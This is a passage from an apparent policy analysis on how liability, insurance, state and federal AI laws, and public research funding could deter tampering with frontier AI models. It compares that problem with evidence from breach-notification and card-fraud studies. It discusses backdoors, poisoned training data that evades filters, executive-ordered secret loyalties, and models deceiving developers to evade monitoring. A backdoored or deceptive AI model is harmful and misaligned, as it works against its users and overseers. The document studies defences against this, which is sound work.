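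In the invented example, a larger policy raises integrity spending more. If its premium reflected risk perfectly, the developer that can pay $3 billion would raise its spending from $53.2 million to $54 million with $100 million of cover, and to $67.5 million with $2 billion of cover. Even the higher amount is well short of $90 million because $4 billion of the harm remains uncovered.

A mutual would give competitors a reason to check one another's security, since each would share in the others' losses. It would also let them see how their rivals train models, which developers may resist. Trout notes that insurers are exempt from much of US antitrust law but not from its ban on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a rival.

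A specialist insurer with a monopoly could also discourage safety improvements. If the mutual paid for a much better backdoor audit, courts applying a negligence rule might expect every member to use it, and the mutual would have to pay more claims against those that hadn't. Trout acknowledges that such an insurer might bring careless companies up to the usual standard without wanting to raise it. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

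A law that covered only catastrophes might also miss the tampered coding model described at the start, which did modest damage to each of thousands of firms. To cover that case, the law would have to treat the combined losses from one backdoor as a single event.

### Why insurance needs liability behind it

The draft report of a California working group on frontier AI suggested that insurance could make companies bear the costs they impose on others. Weil and Arnold (2025) replied in comments on the draft that a liability policy pays only what the developer legally owes, so a company that doesn't expect to be liable has no reason to buy one. Requiring it to insure wouldn't help much, because the premium would reflect the claims the insurer expected to pay rather than the harm the company caused.

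In the earlier example of a $100 million loss under American law, the developer owed other people only $1 million. Its insurer would gain almost nothing by sending inspectors to prevent the rest of the loss.

Poor tracing has a similar effect. If victims trace a compromise to the developer only one time in five, even a perfectly accurate premium would lead the developer to spend just $42.9 million on integrity, the same as under liability alone.

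Weil and Arnold also warn against safe harbours, laws that protect a company from being sued if it meets certain requirements. A developer might ask for one in return for passing its insurer's inspections. If it got one, the insurer would have less to lose and less reason to inspect carefully.

Trout agrees that insurance depends on clear liability, and adds that an insurer will pay for lawyers instead of safety when that is a cheaper way to reduce claims, as some cyber insurers have done. For example, the insurer might discourage a written report on how an attacker reached the training data, because victims could use the report in court. Trout proposes strict liability combined with laws that force companies to disclose incidents.

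### What an integrity condition would contain

An insurance policy that only required developers to take reasonable steps against tampering would be of little use, because after a compromise the developer and insurer would argue over what was reasonable. The policy has to require measures that an inspector can check.

Published guidance supplies some of the wording. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and encrypting them both in storage and in transit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to look for controls on data handling, access to the model and the integrity of updates. An insurer could turn these into specific terms:

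- Nobody, including the chief executive, can change the training data, the weights or the released model alone.
- The model serving customers matches its signed fingerprint, and the insurer can check this without warning.
- Staff can't edit the provenance records of their own work.
- Outside auditors search for backdoors before each release. The insurer plants backdoors in test copies to find out how many the auditors catch.
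- The developer reports suspected tampering within a few days and keeps old checkpoints for investigators.

The policy also has to define what counts as a compromise. A narrow definition might cover altered weights but not the altered instructions that made Grok talk about South Africa in 2025. It might also cover deliberate poisoning but not the accidental kind that Banerjee describes in Grok 4, even though both would cause customers the same harm.

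If finding a backdoor led to a higher premium or a refused claim, the developer would have another reason not to look for one. The insurer could instead promise to cover any tampering that the developer found and reported promptly, and refuse claims only when the developer concealed it. The insurer could also revise its terms at each annual renewal, which is faster than amending a law.

### Standards and policies that mention tampering

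AIUC-1, which comes from Trout's employer and covers AI agents, is the nearest thing to an insurer's standard. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a summary of the January 2026 version, lists 49 controls. Several would make tampering harder by requiring companies to restrict administrators' access, protect the systems on which the model runs, record who approved each important change, and monitor access by third parties. None of the 49 summaries mentions backdoors or poisoned training data. The full standard may go further, since Open Cybersecurity's website lists "model integrity verification" under the control for protecting deployed models.

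AIUC-1 mainly suits companies that build agents on someone else's model. It requires them to investigate their model's supplier, including its security and data handling, but a bank or a small software company has no way to inspect a frontier developer's training run. The standard also requires outside tests for harmful answers at least every three months, though a model with a well-hidden backdoor could pass all of them.

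The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The code is voluntary, but an insurer could make following it a condition of cover.

At least one insurer, AXA XL, explicitly covers data poisoning, the contamination of training data. In October 2024 it began offering an addition to its cyber policy that includes this cover for businesses that develop their own generative models (AXA XL, 2024). The company says poisoning can leave a business with an expensive clean-up and lawsuits. Reed Smith, a law firm, describes AXA XL as one of the first insurers to cover the risks of building generative models, which traditional cyber policies had excluded as new and potentially catastrophic.

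The details limit how much this would help. AXA XL's *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, a product sheet, defines data poisoning as a type of cyberattack, so accidental contamination might not count. It doesn't mention altered weights or secret loyalties, and it says that cover depends on the wording of each policy. Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks* reports that the endorsement doesn't cover risks from popular chatbots such as ChatGPT. A business that trained its own model might therefore have cover, while a bank that relied on a tampered commercial chatbot would not.

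Other policies with "AI" in the name address different problems. The insurer Coalition has extended its cyber policies to cover security failures caused by AI and fraud using deepfakes, according to InsurTech Insights. That would help a company if an attacker used AI against it, but not necessarily if an attacker altered the company's own model.

Customers may find it harder to insure themselves against a compromised frontier model. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply AI models, at least for now, because one failure could affect too many policyholders at once. They suggest a mutual for frontier developers as one way to cover the largest risks. If insurers adopt the exclusion and nobody sets up a mutual, a customer such as a bank would have no cover of its own for these losses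 and could recover little from the developer.

### Tampering ordered by executives

Liability policies normally exclude harm that the policyholder causes on purpose. That could include harm from a model whose developer's chief executive ordered a small team to make it secretly loyal to him or her. Under California's Insurance Code, an insurer isn't liable for a policyholder's wilful act but must still pay for negligence. Trout therefore limits the argument for regulation by insurance to accidents.

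Tampering by a foreign spy is an accident from the developer's point of view, and insurers routinely cover outside attacks. Many cyber policies also cover sabotage by an ordinary employee, but not if senior executives knew about it. A policy could therefore cover a secret loyalty that a junior engineer planted in a model, but not the same loyalty if the chief executive ordered it.

The exclusion makes sense, because otherwise an executive could profit from the loyalty and leave the insurer to pay the damages. But the premium then doesn't reflect this risk, so the developer saves nothing on its premium by reducing it. Victims would have to rely on the developer's own assets for compensation. Even after tampering by a junior employee, the insurer might delay payment while it tried to prove that someone senior had known.

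Conditions of cover could still help to prevent tampering that the policy doesn't pay for. An insurer worried about spies and disgruntled engineers might require that nobody be able to change a model alone, and this rule would obstruct the chief executive too. It would work better if access records went straight to the insurer, since executives can often override internal controls. If insurance were compulsory, an executive couldn't escape the insurer's inspections by cancelling the policy. A captive insurer, which is owned by the company it insures, would offer much less protection because the executive might control it as well.

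The law could go further and require the insurer to pay victims even when an executive was responsible, then allow it to recover the money from the developer and the executive. The premium would then have to reflect the risk of executive misconduct. If the developer went bankrupt, the insurer would bear the loss. In a mutual, where developers insure one another, that loss would fall on the developer's competitors, so they would have a strong reason to demand controls over one another's executives before agreeing to share the risk.

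## The case for relying on regulation, public funding or buyers instead

Liability and insurance influence a developer only through the damages and premiums it expects to pay. A government could instead tell developers which precautions to take, fund research that isn't being done, or leave it to customers to demand safer models.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of controlling a dangerous activity. Liability makes the injurer pay after an accident, while regulation requires precautions before one. To choose between them, he asked who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and which system costs less to run.

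Developers usually know more than regulators about the precautions they could take, which favours liability. A developer knows what its precautions cost and how much they slow its researchers down, while a regulator who guesses wrong will demand too much or too little. The developer's advantage is smaller for tampering, because a developer may not know that anyone has altered its model. Intelligence agencies also know more than most companies about how foreign states operate. Banerjee and Aarne point out that federal agencies have decades of experience in countering hostile states and insiders.

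The case for regulation is stronger when the harm could be too large for the developer to pay for. A large developer could pay for the $100 million loss in the earlier example, but perhaps not for the collapse of a power grid. A compulsory precaution protects the public regardless of how much money the developer has.

Shavell argues that victims might not sue if each of them lost only a little, if the harm took years to appear, or if nobody can tell who caused it. All three could be true of a backdoor in a coding model, and that is the best argument for regulating model integrity. Without waiting for a victim to prove anything, an inspector can discover that one employee acting alone could change the training data.

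Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike. That advantage is smaller for frontier AI because there are few developers to inspect. Assigning 20 full-time inspectors to each of five developers, at $400,000 a year per inspector, would cost $40 million a year, or $8 million per developer.

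The Gordon–Loeb example shows what a minimum standard could achieve. Without one, the hypothetical developer spends $21.6 million, and the total of its spending and everyone's expected harm is $338 million. If a regulator required it to spend $60 million, the chance of compromise would fall from 3.2% to 1.4%, whether or not victims could trace the harm, and the total would fall to $203 million. Even if the regulator mistakenly required $200 million, more than twice the best amount, the total would still fall to $248 million. These figures assume that the regulator chooses measures as productive as the developer's own, which is difficult to do.

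### Schwarcz and Wolff on crude premiums

Some supporters of regulation think insurers would be worse than officials at choosing safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that greater liability would leave much of that choice to insurers. Insurers have little data on AI incidents, because companies rarely have to report them and sometimes nobody can tell whether AI was involved. Most insurers also lack staff who can examine complex AI systems, and experts disagree about which safeguards work best.

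Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to price AI cover as they price most cyber cover, based on the customer's revenue and industry, with little reward for better security. Like Trout, they warn that insurers may use lawyers to reduce claims instead of making customers safer.

Part of this argument depends on competition among insurers. Brokers and customers press them to keep security checks brief, and an insurer that asks for more can lose business. That pressure would be weaker in Trout's compulsory mutual, where developers would share one another's losses. The shortage of data would remain, though, because five developers with perhaps one known compromise between them would give an actuary almost no basis for estimating risk.

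Schwarcz and Wolff prefer laws that make companies report risks and incidents. They accept that regulators would also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. But a regulator can compel every developer to disclose what it knows, which insurers were never able to do in two decades of selling cyber insurance.

### Ramakrishnan's case for oversight in advance

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but doesn't think it should be the main safeguard, partly because liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. Better information may be the most urgent need in AI governance, so Ramakrishnan would have the law require developers to investigate and reduce risks, with outsiders checking their work.

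Liability can even encourage recklessness in a developer close to bankruptcy. Suppose a developer learns that an intruder poisoned its coding model, and expects to owe more in damages than it owns. A second disaster would cost it little more, while a hugely successful new model might save it, so it has a reason to rush the next model through training without proper audits. A larger damages award would not prevent this, but an inspector would if they could stop the release.

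Ramakrishnan quotes an earlier essay in which he and the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that regulation might begin with disclosure, including of how developers monitor insider threats and risky internal uses of their models. Both are relevant to tampering. Product liability mostly doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is close to what Schwarcz and Wolff want. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law therefore covers integrity as well as theft, at least for weights. But it leaves the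 choice of measures to the developer and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

The reporting rule is much narrower. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone altered a coding model's weights and the resulting flaws cost banks $100 million but injured no one, the rule wouldn't require a report.

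New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same duty to protect unreleased weights from modification. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that altering weights again counts as an incident only if death or injury follows.

Another part of New York's definition might apply to a secret loyalty before it hurts anyone. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But it excludes deception that appears during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer whose audit exposed a secret loyalty might have nothing to report.

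Neither state's duty clearly covers poisoned training data. When a developer trains on text that an attacker planted on a public website, the developer itself changes the weights and is authorized to do so. The duties also don't seem to cover changes to a model's standing instructions, such as the ones that made Grok talk about South Africa.

### The federal proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would remove the injury requirement, so any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights would be a critical safety incident. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed their own frameworks.

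The largest developers would also need an assessment from a licensed verification organisation. That organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. Like an insurer, it would therefore have an incentive to inspect carefully.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique of the bill, notes that the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company that built it. This would help if someone found a backdoor, because the developer might otherwise keep a profitable model running while it investigated.

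Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have not always emphasised tampering. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists unauthorised access to model weights and their theft as incidents but omits modification, which the bill includes. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to do the testing. How well the Act protected model integrity would depend on what the tests covered, because testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon reveals very little about whether it has a backdoor.

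Regulators can't enforce a test that doesn't exist, which limits all forms of advance regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including third-party audits and a condition on government purchases, rely on methods that nobody has yet developed. Inspectors can already check who can change the weights and whether the released model matches its signed fingerprint, but they can't reliably certify that a model has no secret loyalty.

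### Paying for the missing research

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to help develop the missing methods, since they doubt that companies will pay for them. Existing methods, such as data filters, need to improve a lot. In Anthropic's experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. They contained roughly 287,000 tokens (words or parts of words). If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would need 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens. A very large model might train on 100 trillion tokens, so the poison would still be less than 0.0003% of the total.

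That comes to about 250,000 documents, and the Pravda network has published millions. The calculation assumes that 250 surviving documents would be enough to poison a much larger model, and that the documents look innocent enough for developers to collect. But it is also optimistic to assume a filter that is 99.9% accurate. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, a technique for producing poisoned data that gets past defenders even when they know exactly what the attack is meant to achieve.

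They recommend four kinds of government action:

- Government red teams would attack developers' defences with their permission. Intelligence staff would try to break into the systems, while private specialists would try to poison test models. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could be compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten skilled attackers with up to $1 million, and the highest against 1,000 people working for years with nearly $1 billion.
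- An information-sharing centre would let developers, data-centre operators and intelligence agencies warn one another about attacks. It would need legal protection, because competitors who share such information might break antitrust law.
- Agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund work on detecting subverted models, securing the computers that train them and safely using models that nobody fully trusts.

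The precedent for the red teams is a 1997 military exercise called Eligible Receiver. Staff from the National Security Agency used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings led to the organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command.

Some members of Congress support similar ideas. A June 2026 draft bill would have a federal centre write voluntary standards on threats including "model tampering", according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In July, Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to help developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses.

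Public funding can produce better audits, but it can't make developers use them. Suppose publicly funded research doubles the productivity of integrity spending in the Gordon–Loeb example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Tools and incentive | Integrity spending | Chance of compromise | Spending plus all expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools, developer counts its own harm | $21.6 million | 3.2% | $338 million |
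| Better tools, developer counts its own harm | $17.4 million | 2.2% | $241 million |
| Existing tools, developer counts all harm | $90 million | 1% | $190 million |
| Better tools, developer counts all harm | $65.7 million | 0.7% | $136 million |

Without liability, the research saves $97 million for each developer like this one, so it could justify a good deal of public spending. Part of that saving goes to the developer, which spends $4.2 million less on integrity. Under full liability, the same research saves only $54 million, because the developer is already more careful. Even so, the total cost is lowest when liability and the research are combined.

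The red teams would also be less useful to customers and insurers than they could be, because neither could find out which company had failed. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results, so that attackers can't use them as a guide, and sharing only anonymised lessons with other developers.

### Leaving it to buyers

The most sceptical view of liability comes from Shavell and another law-and-economics scholar, A. Mitchell Polinsky. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argue that makers of widely sold products already have good reasons to be careful, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators often set safety rules. They conclude that liability adds little safety for such products, and estimate that its legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

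The argument works best when customers hear about accidents and know which product was responsible, as they usually do after a plane crash. Customers of a compromised model may notice nothing wrong for years, and they don't factor in losses to strangers when deciding what to buy.

Large customers could detect some breaches of integrity. Banerjee and Aarne want security standards to cover attestation, in which a developer proves to a customer which version of a model it is running and with which standing instructions. A bank could use this to detect a swapped model or an unapproved change to the instructions, but not poisoning that happened before the developer signed the weights.

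The US government has more bargaining power than most customers. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. If the department required an integrity audit before buying a model, every other customer of that model would benefit too. A developer could limit this benefit by making a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did for national security agencies in 2025.

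Buyers who can't inspect a model themselves need someone they trust to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine developers' confidential records, interview staff and study how models work internally. The paper defines four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Today's audits therefore offer little protection against a chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model and controls what the auditors see.

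Another difficulty is that an auditor who depends on a developer's fees may avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring other ways to pay auditors and creating a public body to supervise them. Auditors will soon have more work. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### What developers do voluntarily

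On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller experiments continued.

The delay shows that a developer will sometimes make a real sacrifice without a court order. It is weaker evidence of what developers would do if they faced no legal threat, because California had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier and Congress was considering several bills. Anthropic also chose how long to delay, and its competitors were not obliged to wait.

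In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate not to rely on voluntary commitments, which "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. Voluntary efforts can still help regulators. If Anthropic published what it changed during the delay and what each change cost, officials would know better what they could reasonably require of other developers.

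### Combining these approaches with liability and insurance

In a second 1984 article, Shavell showed that regulation and liability generally work better together than either does alone. Regulation sets a minimum for companies that could escape liability or couldn't pay damages, and liability encourages others to go further. Because of this added incentive, the minimum can be lower than it would need to be under regulation alone. For model integrity, the minimum could consist of measures that inspectors can already verify, such as access controls, provenance records and signed checkpoints.

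NIST standards could strengthen negligence claims even if nobody had to follow them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because American courts ask what care was reasonable and not just what was customary. In 1932, a court found a tugboat unfit because it had no working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't carry one. By the same reasoning, a developer that ignored a published standard on checkpoints could not defend itself simply by showing that its competitors ignored it too.

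Insurers would benefit from better incident reports, especially if the law required developers to report tampering that had not yet injured anyone. New York could easily use such reports in supervising insurers, because the office that will administer the RAISE Act is in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurance. If the office learned that developers were often finding poisoned data, the department could ask insurers whether their policies covered it.

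Government contracts could also require frontier developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This requirement could take effect without a new liability law, and would stop a developer from relying on a policy that doesn't mention AI. But it wouldn't help the shops in the $100 million example, because the developer owes them nothing under current law.

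## Has liability made firms spend more on security?

The case for liability rests on the prediction that companies will spend more on security if they have to pay for other people's losses. The best test would be whether software makers spent more after suddenly becoming liable for insecure products. That test isn't available, because contract terms and the rule against recovering purely financial losses have mostly protected software makers from damages.

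Lawsuits may eventually show whether liability has made firms spend more on security. In 2023, criminals stole data through flaws in file-transfer software made by Progress Software and Fortra. Mayer Brown's *2024 Cyber Litigation Legal Update* (2024) counts 279 federal complaints after the two incidents, although many such suits are against companies that used the software. The parties in data-breach cases argue most often about whether the claimant has suffered any actual or imminent harm. A defendant that wins that argument can end the case before it has to hand over internal documents. Researchers may also be able to compare software makers' behaviour before and after the European Union's new product liability directive takes effect, at least for the kinds of harm it covers.

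Until then, the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured spending, security and harm, but one can change without the others. A company can spend more on products that don't work, and harm can fall because victims protect themselves. The table grades each body of evidence by how closely it resembles a frontier developer facing liability for tampering.

| Evidence | Who pays, and for what | What researchers measured | Resemblance |
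|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machines in Britain and the US | Banks, for disputed withdrawals (US only) | Spending and fraud, roughly | Fairly close, except that customers notice the loss |
| The 2015 change to US card rules | Shops without chip readers, for counterfeit-card losses | Adoption of readers, fraud | Partial, because the rule named a single precaution |
| Breach-notification laws | Companies, mainly for telling victims | Software updates, breaches, identity theft | Weak, because victims' losses mostly stay with victims |
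| Published software flaws | Software makers, through their reputations | Speed of repairs, share prices | Right industry, but no damages |
| Product liability in manufacturing | Manufacturers, for injuries | Research spending | Real damages, but a different industry |

### Cash machines in Britain and America

In the 1980s and early 1990s, British and American banks ran similar cash machines under different rules. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. A British customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without the bank's records.

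According to Anderson's 2001 article, British banks grew careless as a result and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security than European banks. Anderson and Moore later attributed the British problem to staff who knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. On this account, liability improved how banks used their security budgets without increasing them.

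The two countries' banks differed in other ways, and the comparison lacks detailed figures. Moore notes that banks are reluctant to publish them.

The banks were nevertheless in a similar position to a developer that hosts its own model, because they ran the machines and only they could fix them. The main difference is that a bank customer sees a missing $200 on the next statement and complains, whereas a developer's customers may never notice a backdoor.

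### The 2015 shift in card losses

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard made a similar change by contract on 1 October 2015. Until then, the bank that had issued the real card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit in an American shop. From then on, the shop bore the loss if the real card had a chip and the shop could read only magnetic stripes. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes it much harder to copy than a stripe.

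Shops responded quickly. Visa reported that the number of American locations accepting its chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in 2019. Counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Petrol stations, which had until April 2021 to upgrade their pumps, did so more slowly.

Criminals also moved online, where a chip doesn't help. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, but remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose by about 6%. Some of the increase in remote fraud would have happened anyway, because people were shopping online more.

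The rule applied to the whole country at once, so nobody can compare shops that faced it with similar shops that didn't. Banks were also issuing millions of chip cards at the time, and the shops that upgraded first may have been more careful. Still, such rapid adoption is strong evidence that shops bought equipment to avoid losses that someone else used to bear.

The card rule would be harder to copy for AI developers. It named one device, anyone could see whether a shop had it, and the networks could trace each loss to a particular terminal. There is no equivalent of the chip reader for hidden tampering. The shift of card fraud to online purchases has a closer parallel in AI. If liability led developers to protect their hosted models better, an attacker might poison a freely downloadable model instead.

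### Breach laws and companies' precautions

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state began requiring companies to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. A company that suffers a breach has to pay for letters and call centres, often offers free credit monitoring, and may lose customers. It usually doesn't have to repay what thieves take from the victims. Some states let people sue, but often only for late notification.

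California's data breach disclosure law was the first, and no other state had one in force until 2005. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) used this gap to test whether companies took more care. Websites reveal which version of server software they run, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, had recorded this for years. Murciano-Goroff used these records to compare the change among Californian firms with the change among firms elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. The main sample covers about 14,000 websites of firms such as restaurants, shops and nursing homes. Their customers mostly live nearby, so firms outside California had little reason to follow its law.

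After the law passed, Californian firms that used Apache, the most popular server software, ran versions about ten days newer than they otherwise would have. The average version was 19 months old, so this was about a 1.7% improvement. The estimate rises to as much as 2.8% under different assumptions about firms that hid their version number. Firms with more than 250 employees improved by roughly 7%. Firms that used Microsoft's server software showed no significant change, though the data include only its major versions.

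Only California changed its law during these years, so anything else that affected firms there could look like an effect of the law. The age of a firm's software also measures effort rather than spending. Apache's updates were free, but installing them took staff time and could break a website.

The law probably prevented very few attacks through this route. Murciano-Goroff writes that using software one month older raises the odds of a successful hack by 18.5%. But the estimate uses the logarithm of the software's age, so the 18.5% applies to software about 2.7 times as old. On that basis, using software 2.8% newer would reduce the odds by only about 0.5%.

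The Gordon–Loeb model predicts that a small added cost would raise security spending only slightly. If a notification law raised the hypothetical developer's own loss from $1 billion to $1.05 billion, its optimal spending on integrity would rise by 3.6%, from $21.6 million to $22.4 million. Full liability would raise that loss to $10 billion, so the Californian result is weak evidence about what full liability would do.

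Companies also choose the precautions that a law rewards. Many states excuse a company from notifying anyone if the stolen data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study in which the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that hospitals in states with notification laws encrypted more of their data. They found no fall in publicised data losses, and losses through employee fraud and missing equipment rose. Encryption does little to stop an insider who is allowed to read the data. Similarly, developers would probably use signed checkpoints if a law protected those that did, even if poisoned training data was the greater danger.

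Two other studies that followed companies as states passed notification laws one after another suggest very different responses. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports that companies subject to the laws suffered significantly fewer breaches. They were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to correct weaknesses in their IT controls. The effect was stronger among companies that relied more on sensitive customer data. This is the most encouraging result for supporters of liability, because companies both took more precautions and had fewer breaches.

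*Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* finds that companies held more cash after the laws passed. Companies that suffered breaches also held more cash and reduced their investment. Extra cash helps a company survive a claim but doesn't prevent the breach. Larger reserves would still let an AI developer pay victims more of the damages it owes.

### Breach laws and identity theft

Other researchers have asked whether notification laws reduced harm to consumers. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses identity-theft reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 to compare states that had adopted a law with states that hadn't yet. The data include two observations a year for each of the 50 states, 800 in all.

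Romanosky and colleagues estimated that adopting a data breach disclosure law reduced reported identity theft by 5.7%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%. Murciano-Goroff reports the published version's figure as 6.1%. When Romanosky and colleagues measured thefts per person instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant.

The estimate covers all reported identity theft, including theft unrelated to data breaches. In the surveys the paper cites, between 12% and 35% of identity theft came from companies that held or handled the victim's information. To reduce the total by 5.7%, the laws would have had to prevent between a sixth and almost half of those thefts, and the higher figure is hard to believe.

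Romanosky and colleagues did not observe what companies spent. Consumers who received a letter about a breach may have protected themselves, for example by closing an account, although many ignored the warning. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered. The researchers found that stricter laws, including those that let people sue, reduced identity theft no more than weaker ones.

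Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, extended the data to 2020 and examined the laws' provisions separately. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing weights that gave the two similar levels of identity theft before adoption.

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Any notification law | −5.6% |
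| Companies must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must notify credit agencies | −7.7% |
| Companies must notify by a deadline | −9.3% |
| Law covers encrypted data stolen with its key | −11.5% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| No exception for breaches that a company judges harmless | +4.9% |

The right to sue had the smallest effect of the provisions that reduced identity theft, and that effect faded over time. Identity theft reports rose in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina after they adopted it. Notifying a regulator was associated with a reduction almost three times as large. This supports the view that developers should report incidents to officials who can act on them, though it doesn't show that larger damages would have failed.

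Kesari's summary gives no margins of error for these averages. Many victims of identity theft never report it, and a national company may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would hide part of a law's effect. An earlier study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff, using data up to 2015, also found that the right to sue reduced identity theft, but it found that deadlines increased it.

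Murciano-Goroff reports that Sullivan and Maniff also found that laws capping civil penalties reduced identity theft more than laws without caps, and suggests that companies facing smaller penalties may report breaches more promptly. Smaller penalties may also give companies less reason to prevent breaches. Higher damages would create the same conflict for AI developers if they encouraged developers to prevent backdoors but discouraged them from looking for existing ones.

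Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied breaches directly, using records for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019 collected by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit. They found no significant change in the number of breaches or the number of stolen records, even in states where people could sue over late notice. Identity theft fell during the early years of the laws, but not over the whole period.

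Vaaler and Greenwood describe these results as "precisely estimated nulls", but the margins of error are wide. For notification laws in general, the estimate is consistent with anything from 24% fewer breaches to 21% more. For laws with a right to sue, it ranges from 42% fewer to more than twice as many. In their test for the number of stolen records, even an 80% reduction would count as too small to be meaningful, because the number varies so much between states and years.

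Breach counts are also hard to interpret because notification laws force companies to disclose breaches they would previously have kept secret, so known breaches can increase while actual breaches fall. Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft partly to avoid this problem. Vaaler and Greenwood tried to reduce it by allowing for national trends and separately examining health-care breaches, which companies report to the federal government. A liability law for AI could create the same problem if it prompted developers to disclose tampering they now keep secret.

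### What companies do after an attack

The financial penalty for a breach has often been modest. Romanosky and colleagues report that ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees. The retailer TJX put the cost of a breach of more than 47 million customer records at $178 million, but its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later.

Customers don't punish companies for long either. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* found that a hospitality company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered after a breach exposed more than 380 million customer records. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no fall in revenue after a breach at a large American retailer. Each study covers only one breach, and customers of an AI developer might react more strongly to a model that had worked against them than to leaked records.

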